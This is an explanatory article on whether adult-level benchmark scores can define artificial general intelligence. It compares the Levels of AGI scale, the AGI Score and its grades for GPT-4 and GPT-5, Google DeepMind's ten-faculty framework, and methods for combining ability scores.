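# Adult-level benchmark performance as a definition of general intelligence in AI

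## What "general intelligence" and "adult level" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with human-like breadth of ability, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about how much ability the term requires. On one popular view, an AI system has general intelligence once it performs as well as an adult across the main kinds of mental work, which is usually judged by comparing its test scores with people's. The view is attractive because adults are the one case of general intelligence that hardly anybody disputes. But it doesn't specify which adult to use as the standard, and a test score may be a sign of intelligence without being intelligence itself.

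A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. The systems tested are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of it and can then answer questions, write and solve problems. Each model has a context window, the amount of text and other input it can process at once. An agent is a model that takes actions in a loop, such as running commands or clicking, until it has finished a task. Even the companies that sell agents define the word differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on independent work on a user's behalf with Anthropic's emphasis on the model's control over its own process and tools.

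A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, and recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that the result is awkward. It is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

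### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that the technology, along with molecular manufacturing, could start a new arms race. Burnell and colleagues quote his definition, which describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

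The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had not heard of Gubrud's paper when, in about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI. They had been calling it "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the phrase but liked its echo of the g factor, psychologists' statistical measure of how far people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. He also thought the word "general" was a problem, because no real system will ever be totally general.

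Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" because they felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. She says the definition then narrowed too, because robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry. People dropped physical tasks and used the term to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

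Neither founding definition mentions a typical or educated adult. Gubrud's depends on whether a machine can fill a human role. Goertzel and Pennachin's book emphasizes self-understanding, autonomy and learning to solve problems the system did not know about when it was built. Many of the pioneers expected machines to pass the human level without stopping there. In an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel still calls that level "an arbitrary point". The adult threshold was added later, and people who use it need to justify setting it there.

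### Three families of definition

Most current definitions belong to one of three families, which differ in what they count as the achievement.

Ability definitions count the mental capacities a system has. Legg's own definition is an example, since it classes a system as an AGI if it beats typical human performance on nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) also uses an ability definition. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and its AGI Score gives a system's closeness to that standard as a percentage.

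Economic definitions judge a system by the work it can do. In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the company's view that its model GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI in that sense. This definition is stricter than "adult level" in requiring a system to outperform people with little supervision, but it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI", credit the definition with supplying a yardstick but doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence. They would also count a system's ability to do a job even if legal or social barriers kept it from ever doing that job.

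Learning definitions base intelligence on the ability to acquire skills. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks that are new to it. This approach goes back at least to Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

The families of definitions can disagree about the same system. One that answers any examination question as well as a graduate but retains nothing from one day to the next might do very well on a list of abilities and badly as an employee. A system that starts out ignorant but masters any trade in a week would have the opposite profile on its first morning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against six positions, using evidence from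 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition that counts raw task performance. It did not hold under the Levels of AGI scheme, the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues or Chollet's approach. The economic family could not be applied without data on labour, and the sixth position does not allow yes-or-no answers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, and systems have improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts carry little weight today. The more durable observation is that the claim combines the phrase "well-educated adult", which comes from a demanding definition, with a way of counting ("many tasks") that comes from an easy one.

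### Which adults, and on what terms

The best-known attempt to specify the comparison is the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 and revised in September 2025. It grades depth of performance separately from breadth, so a system can rate high on a single task but low as a general system. To reach a level as a general AI, a system must meet that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill. The revision renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept its threshold.

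| Level | Threshold | Single-task example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based language program |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
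| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

The comparison group changes at Level 2 ("Competent"). From that level upward, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of written English compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and they place OpenAI's economic definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

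Legg and Allan Dafoe also co-authored two other papers from the same company, which compare AI with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people mostly acquire by growing up and going to school. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and in the same sentence equates this with "Competent AGI", which refers to the median skilled human. The slip may do no harm for the paper's broad purposes, but the median human and the median skilled human can differ greatly in ability.

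A system's percentile depends on which adults it is compared with and what they have learned. In a hypothetical random sample of 1,000 adults, 200 can play chess and 800 do not know the rules. A system that plays legal but weak chess would beat 40 of the 200 players. Among all 1,000 adults, it outranks those 40 and the 800 who cannot play, which puts it at the 84th percentile. Among the players alone, it is at the 20th percentile, below the median required for "Competent". If the 800 then took a month of lessons and the system could still beat 240 of them, it would outrank only 280 of the 1,000 adults and fall below the median of the whole group, even though the system had not changed.

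In general, if a share *s* of the population has a skill, and the system outranks a fraction *q* of those who have it, its standing in the whole population is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *q*

With *s* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.2, this gives the 0.84 above. When nearly everyone has a skill, such as holding a conversation, *s* is close to 1 and the choice of group hardly matters. When fewer than half of people have it, the formula gives more than 0.5 even if *q* is zero, so any system with the rudiments beats the median adult. A random-adult standard therefore means little for law, radiology or Portuguese. The skilled-adult standard is too strict, even at the 50th percentile. Somebody who matched the median lawyer at law, the median radiologist at reading scans and the median translator at Portuguese would be a prodigy, and if the list of tasks contains enough trades, no human reaches "Competent".

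The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" or what proportion a system must pass, though they guess it will be very high but below 100 percent.

Comparisons between people and machines also depend on the test conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask that both get the same instructions, response format and tools. They give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which would measure searching instead if the system could search the internet. Taking tools away from both sides gives a controlled comparison, but few people now work without them. Morris and colleagues point out that anyone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should probably compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative. Tools and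 schooling also improve over time and raise the human baseline, which is why Genewein and colleagues tie their standard to the people of today.

### Should a definition exclude most people?

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues against defining AGI as the ability to do whatever any human can do. A few people can do what Einstein did, so a system that must match any human at anything must match geniuses in every field at once. No person meets that standard. Yet people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them is flawed. The writer suspects that people accidentally mislead by presenting AGI as a human-level milestone and then calling it distant because current models fall short of a level that almost no human reaches.

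The post replaces the single bar with three. Baby AGI can solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below the average, and the writer thinks it clearly exists already. Weak AGI reasons as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning as it works. Strong AGI can do everything the average person can do on a computer. Legg defines the levels differently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His "minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, which makes it similar to strong AGI, and his "full AGI" covers the whole human range, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

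The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the bar for general intelligence has been lowered, not raised. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he argues that Legg moved the goalposts by subtly redefining the term as "typical human performance". Marcus's own tests include writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, which most people could not do.

A blunter reply is that average ability is too low a bar for AGI, which people have hoped for and feared for decades because it could transform or destroy civilisation. On this view, the achievements that changed the world came from people who could do what most cannot, so applying the term to a machine of average ability misleads everyone who remembers the older usage. Defenders of the lower bar answer that the older literature mostly attributed those dangers to superintelligence, which already has its own name.

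I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ the two sides are closer than they look, because no machine is likely to be average in the way a person is.

Current models far exceed people at some tasks and trail them at others, which researchers call a jagged profile. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first system to reach the median human level on most tasks will be superhuman on many of them. Because the system will be software, its owners will also be able to run many copies of it. A thousand copies of an average clerk would not equal Einstein, but their combined work would still matter. The objection is a sound warning about consequences, but it gives no reason to deny that an average person has general intelligence.

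Another reply keeps the average person as the standard but compares the machine with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. Most people in the world cannot play chess, yet a machine that could not learn to play passably would hardly seem general. Allowing a month's training fixes the fault in the random-adult standard, since it brings *s* close to 1 for any skill that a month can teach. But the machine seems to need the same month for the comparison to be fair, because it cannot know a particular firm's private procedures in advance any more than a new employee can. The test then largely measures learning and retention, so a standard that began in the ability family now belongs mostly to the learning family.

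### Scores as evidence and scores as definition

Suppose everyone agreed on the people, the tasks and the tools, and a system then scored at adult level on every task. One could conclude that the scores are good evidence that the system has general intelligence, or that general intelligence consists in scoring at that level. On the second view, there is no further question about whether the system has it.

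Passing a driving test is evidence that someone can drive, not the definition of being able to drive. Examiners watch a learner for well under an hour and infer that he or she can cope with unfamiliar roads. The inference works because people learn to drive in such a way that somebody who can park, merge and give way on the test route can nearly always do it elsewhere. If a candidate had memorised the route with no idea of how to steer around an obstacle, the pass would not show that he or she could drive.

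Cognitive tests for people rely on a similar regularity, that people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. Researchers dispute what this means even in people. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that IQ tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural". For machines, the regularity has to be established case by case. Mitchell objects that a model's good mark on the bar exam does not mean it can go out and do what a person with the same mark could do, since the model may be reproducing its training data. Secret test questions address the problem of memorised answers, but they do not show that the model's remaining skill carries over to work that looks different from the test.

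The inference from benchmark scores to general intelligence has two steps, from scores to abilities and from abilities to general intelligence. The first step always depends on evidence, because scores may not reflect ability if the answers leaked or the task was badly designed. Only the second step could be true by definition, and it is if general intelligence is defined as having certain abilities. If general intelligence is instead defined in terms of learning, a system's abilities are at best evidence of how it acquired them.

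There is some reason to doubt the definitional reading even there. When critics describe a system that has every ability on a list and still cannot learn a job, defenders of the list can sensibly add learning to it, and Burnell and colleagues do include learning among their ten faculties. But anyone who adds learning for this reason is judging the list incomplete by comparing it with a prior idea of general intelligence. That comparison would make no sense if the list were all that "general intelligence" meant.

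The people who design these frameworks mostly treat scores as evidence of general intelligence, not as its definition. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, and they say that cognitive benchmarks cannot replace trials of a system in the work it is meant for. Morris and colleagues would deny a system a level if it failed one task that people can typically do, but they say that passing most of a broad and growing benchmark only justifies assuming generality "for practical purposes". In Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, as The Decoder reports it, a system that passes the typical human tasks goes on to a second stage. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system spend months looking for a weak point, and it qualifies only if they find none. This stage is needed only if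 a system can reach adult-level scores without being generally intelligent.

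## How the adult standard is turned into a score

Scoring a machine against a well-educated adult requires a list of what such an adult can do and a decision about how much of it is enough. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which 33 researchers released in October 2025, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as first author. The others include Gary Marcus, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has long published on the theory of intelligence the paper uses. The definition requires both "versatility" (breadth) and "proficiency" (depth), and the AGI Score combines the two.

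### A map drawn from human test results

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It came out of factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as a sign of a shared ability. Suppose people who can spot the rule in a row of shapes can usually also continue a series of numbers, but are no better than anyone else at remembering names. Factor analysis would then group the shape and number tests under one ability and the name test under another.

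More than a century of such work has produced a hierarchy with the general factor, g, at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as visual processing, and then many narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze by eye. Hendrycks and his co-authors call CHC the best-supported model of human intelligence, and they point out that almost all the major tests clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. They also cite psychologists who dispute the model.

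Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ, a limitation that matters more when testing machines than when testing people. If every adult could do something equally well, their scores would have no spread and the method would not detect the ability, however important it was. A machine may lack such an ability, so an ordinary IQ test would be a poor test of a machine. *A Definition of AGI* includes some tasks that psychologists would have little reason to give a healthy graduate, such as judging whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking a loaf of bread.

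### From ten abilities to 100 points

The framework has ten broad abilities, adapted from those in CHC theory, and each is worth 10 points. "A Definition of AGI" weights them equally to reward breadth, but accepts that other weightings could be reasonable. Each ability has narrower components with their own points.

| Ability | Components and points | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
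| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Find the typing errors in a document |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Count someone's pens after she buys several bags of them |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Plan a 14-day trip around the available flights and a meeting |
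| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combined senses 2 | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | associations 4, meaningful material 3, exact wording or detail 3 | Summarise the end of a draft novel read yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding hallucination 4 | List as many uses for a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Decide which flat pattern will not fold into a given cube |
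| Auditory processing | speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | Decide whether two rhythms are the same |
| Speed | ten tasks at 1 each | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds |

"Theory of mind" here means working out what other people know or believe. "Adaptation" means inferring an unstated sorting rule using only right-or-wrong feedback on each guess.

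Some of the finer weights are odd. Planning has the same weight as musical judgement and a quarter of the weight of transcribing speech. Vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that need images or sound add up to 28 points, so a text-only model could not score above 72, however well it reasoned.

The definition is meant to specify what counts as enough for each component. Science is measured mainly by the Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which American school students take in university-level subjects. A student with the top grade, a 5, is often at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. A system earns one point for performing at that level in physics, chemistry or biology, and the full two points for doing so in any two of them. A third subject adds no points, because the aim is to detect a fair knowledge of science, not command of every branch. Social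 science and history are scored in the same way. For writing, a score of 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, earns all three points.

Other thresholds come from benchmarks for machines. To earn the commonsense points, a system must exceed 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and 80% on a set of simple moral judgements, with internet search switched off and no partial credit. To earn the point for reading a paragraph, it must meet an accuracy threshold on each of three datasets. These thresholds are less informative about adults than the AP grades, which compare a system with people who took the same exam. A score of 85% on a dataset means little until someone measures how well people do on it.

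The paper presents a specification of tasks that anyone can use to examine a system by hand, with the best available benchmarks as supporting evidence. No program computes the total. The paper treats a good benchmark result as usually necessary but not sufficient, since a developer may have trained its model on very similar questions. An examiner who suspects this can reword the questions and check whether the model still answers correctly.

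Relying on graders' judgement has an advantage over using a fixed dataset, which developers can learn to beat. But two careful graders can give the same system different totals. The paper accepts this and leaves readers to decide whether a given grader's judgement is reasonable. A difference of two or three points between systems could easily come from the graders, and the published scores have no margin of error.

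### What a full score means

A score of 100% would count as AGI. It is meant to represent a "highly proficient" educated person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply somebody with a degree. The score is also meant to measure abilities that educated people frequently have, not the pooled knowledge of all experts. Both descriptions can be true, because few people may have every ability on a long list, even if each ability is common.

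The table contains 47 separately weighted components. If each were strictly pass or fail, and every graduate had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, the average score would be 95%, but only about 9% of graduates (0.95 to the power of 47) would get full marks. Real people's abilities are correlated to some extent, which would raise that figure, but a full score would still describe a graduate with unusually even abilities. The scheme allows for specialisation within science, where a person can be ignorant of chemistry without losing marks, but it does not let a gift for languages make up for a poor sense of rhythm.

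The authors exclude physical skills and touch from the score because they want to measure a mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors, although they award a point for speed and accuracy with a mouse pointer. Their sample questions are in English, and some of the cultural ones assume an American test-taker. Social skill has no heading of its own, but parts of it are scored under other headings, such as theory of mind under reasoning and reading facial expressions under vision.

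The AGI Score also leaves out economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* rejects this kind of test because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, and it does not offer the AGI Score as a direct predictor of automation.

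### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The authors graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
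| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the ten marks | 27 | 57 |

Each model's sum, read as a percentage, is its AGI Score. Of the 30 points that separate the models, 7 come from reasoning, 6 from mathematics, 6 from hearing, 4 from vision, 4 from reading and writing, 2 from working memory and 1 from general knowledge. None come from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. According to the paper, the older model, GPT-4, could neither see nor hear, so the 10 points for vision and hearing came from abilities it lacked entirely.

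Readers can infer little about the best systems of late 2026 from these historical scores. In August 2026, the project's website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two scores. Anyone may grade a system, so a later total from another examiner would be legitimate, but a reader would need to see the component scores before comparing it with the 57%.

Total scores rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but both models did much better in knowledge, literacy and mathematics than in other areas. GPT-4 earned 18 of the 30 points for those three subjects and 9 of the 70 for everything else, while GPT-5 earned 29 and 28. The paper attributes this jagged profile to training: models are strong where they have enormous amounts of text to learn from, and weak in what it calls the foundational machinery of thought. People are uneven too, but hardly anyone can get full marks in calculus and remember nothing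 from the day before. The paper compares this to amnesia, the nearest human case.

Newer models still perform unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on questions people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly on repeated attempts. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers were failures of vision.

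Kelly and colleagues selected questions partly for "shock value", meaning how surprising it would be for a leading model to fail. The exam is therefore designed to find dips in the profile and cannot measure how common they are in ordinary use. The results do show that the dips exist in systems far more capable than GPT-5, and that a single attempt at each question can hide them.

### Capability contortions

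A system can sometimes make up for a missing ability by using another. *A Definition of AGI* calls this "capability contortion", and its main example is the use of a large context window in place of long-term memory. A programmer can load a company's entire code base into the window at the start of a session. The model will then answer questions as though it had worked on the code for months, but it will retain nothing afterward, so somebody will have to load everything again for the next session.

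The paper argues that using the context window as memory is expensive, can overload the model's attention when the window is very full, and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of context. It suggests that a real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, as new experiences arrive.

Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages. This reduces false statements, but they think it hides two faults. The model cannot reliably recall facts from its training, and it has no lasting, updatable record of its work with a given user or project. Someone who sees only the correct answers may overestimate how close the system is to general intelligence.

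People also use workarounds. A forgetful doctor with excellent notes can be a good doctor, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for relying on them. The complaint about workarounds is therefore more convincing as a prediction about when a system will fail than as a rule about what should count. If a model with notes and a search tool kept track of a project for six months as well as a colleague could, it would be hard to say what it lacked, unless intelligence were defined partly by how memory works internally. The sample questions support this view. In one, the system must recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, and the correct answer is the same whether it comes from altered weights or a file.

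The idea does justify testing a supposed ability under conditions where the substitute would fail. For memory, that means testing it over a longer period and with more material than the context window can hold.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They had concluded that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework also has ten categories, which they call faculties, but it divides the mind differently from the AGI Score.

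Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Executive functions include planning, holding back a tempting wrong response and switching between ways of thinking. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the basic ones. Each faculty is divided further. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. It also includes forgetting, because outdated information makes a memory harder to use.

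The list draws on tests, laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. The patient studies help identify abilities that factor analysis misses, because an injury can reveal an ability that all healthy adults share and that comparing them would not show.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind give school learning less prominence than the AGI Score does. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up 30% of the AGI Score, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat facts as one part of memory and divide reading and writing between perception and generation. They give metacognition and executive functions a faculty each, while the AGI Score gives planning a single point. Speed is a tenth of the AGI Score, but they would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They also include control of a body or robot, which Hendrycks and his co-authors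 leave out.

The choice of ten faculties is a hypothesis. The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say the link between each faculty and practical performance still needs empirical study.

Their protocol for testing a system has three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and stay private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
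2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education.
3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and set out the ten results as a profile.

The profile should include the uncertainty in each result. A task may be badly worded or test something other than the intended faculty, and the same model can answer the same question very differently on different runs.

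Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle in some real situations, while one above the median on all ten should do well in many. People who beat the median on all ten are much rarer than people who are slightly above average. Half the sample beats the median on any one faculty by definition, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat it on all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a fairly strong link, the share would be one in eleven.

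The paper illustrates three hypothetical profiles but does not grade any real system. The researchers think existing benchmarks are not good enough to fill in a real profile. They see the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks are public.

To help fill the gaps, Google DeepMind released the paper alongside a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Burnell and colleagues explained at the launch that entrants had a month to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, for a share of $200,000 in prizes. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, a test of executive functions based on scheduling shifts. The entrant took the purpose of the contest to be separating real problem-solving from the recall of training data.

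The results came out on 1 June. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site about building software without programming, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark from Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. If the complaints are right, they reflect badly on the judging, but a machine-written test could still be valid, and trying it on people and models would show whether it is. The contest was for new tests that could be used to build a profile, not for a finished profile.

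### How the two designs differ

| | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A highly proficient, well-educated adult, defined through tasks and pass marks | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Test questions | Published examples and datasets, with rewording to catch memorised answers | Private tasks, with independent auditing |
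| Result | Ten marks and a total out of 100% | Ten percentiles, with no total |
| Real systems graded in the paper | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

The two reference groups differ in kind as well as in education. The adult behind the AGI Score is an idealised figure built from examination grades and accuracy thresholds. This makes grading cheap, since nobody has to recruit people, and keeps the standard the same from year to year. But if a threshold is set at the wrong level, the procedure will not reveal the mistake. The DeepMind design would reveal it, because its standard comes from the measured scores of a sample of people. That design requires a large sample to take a long series of tests, and the standard will shift if the population's abilities do.

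The tasks behind GPT-5's 57% are public, so anyone who doubts the score can try them and dispute the marking. Developers can see them too, and rewording a question only partly protects the test if a model has practised on thousands like it. Keeping the questions private deals with that problem, but outsiders then have to take them on trust, which is especially difficult when the organisation that writes them also sells models. Burnell and colleagues address this with independent auditing. *Humanity's First Exam* uses a compromise that would suit either design. It keeps 432 of its 544 questions private and leaves the other 112 open to inspection, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

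The designs also treat workarounds differently. Burnell and colleagues say they care about what a system accomplishes, not how, so they judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A working notebook would count if it was part of the system and the people in the comparison had the same help. Hendrycks and his co-authors would be more inclined to call the notebook a contortion.

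Only the AGI Score has a total, and so a definite threshold for general intelligence. A system can reach 100% only by passing everything. Burnell and colleagues set no threshold, but they agree that a system which trails people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The weights matter only below 100%, where they determine how far away a system appears to be. A model with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, but whether it would be nine-tenths of the way to general intelligence depends on whether abilities of this kind can be added together at all.

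## Whether ten ability scores can be added into one

The AGI Score is an average, so a point gained in one ability offsets a point lost in another. The alternative is a weakest-link rule, which rates a system's generality by its lowest score. Schools use both policies. A pupil with 90% in nine subjects and 0% in the tenth averages 81%, which may be enough to move up a year, unless the school refuses to promote anyone who has failed a subject.

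*A Definition of AGI* supports each side in part. It compares a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts, but still adds the ten scores into a total. It warns that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for long-term memory storage would still be severely limited. It offers the total as a convenience that could mislead, and recommends reporting the ten scores as well.

### The coherence measure

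Averaging and the weakest-link rule are the two ends of a continuous range, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the whole family of formulas between them. The family is the generalized mean:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of abilities and *x_i* is the score on the *i*th ability, as a fraction of full marks. The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

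GPT-5's ten published scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.57. For *p* = 0.5, the square roots of the scores average 0.70, and squaring that gives 0.49. The geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0. The table compares these results with two hypothetical systems.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 0.3 for memory storage | Nine perfect scores and one zero |
|---|---|---|---|
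| *p* = 1 (average) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

To avoid picking a single value of *p*, Fourati averages M_p over every value from −1 to 1, in effect measuring the area under a curve. An even set of scores gives a high, flat curve, while an uneven set makes it drop steeply toward the strict end, *p* = −1. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. The calculation used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 totalled 58%.

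Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with results on hard reasoning tests. A version of GPT-5 solved about 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the lower figure of 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak support because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and an easier set could have produced a score near 58%.

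### How much a zero should count

The strict end of the range is very sensitive to tiny differences near zero. Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. GPT-5's published scores then have a geometric mean of 15%, but replacing each zero with one-hundredth gives 39%. No memory test could distinguish an ability of one-millionth from no ability, so the evidence doesn't favour one replacement over another.

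The grader's judgement matters as much. If an examiner gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its total would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49%. The area measure reduces such jumps but is still arbitrary. When any score is exactly zero, the mean is zero for every *p* from −1 to 0, which is half the range being averaged. The published scores therefore give about 22%, and averaging from 0 to 1 instead would double that to 44%.

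Another objection to the weakest-link rule comes from applying it to people. An adult who is deaf and does not speak would score 0 on auditory processing, so her geometric mean would also be 0, but this would not mean that she lacks general intelligence. A person with profound amnesia would also get a mean of 0. He too may be highly intelligent, but he would be unable to do most jobs. The rule gives both people the same score because it treats every ability on the list as equally essential.

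How much a zero matters depends on what a task requires. *A Definition of AGI* notes that complex tasks rarely use one ability alone, and that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. If a task needs all three, a system that lacks one will fail however good the others are, so the weakest-link rule is about right. But a system with no sense of rhythm can still proofread a contract, so no single value of *p* can suit both tasks. The average overrates a system without memory because so many tasks rely on memory. Testing the system on a broad sample of work could show how many.

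### Units and boundaries

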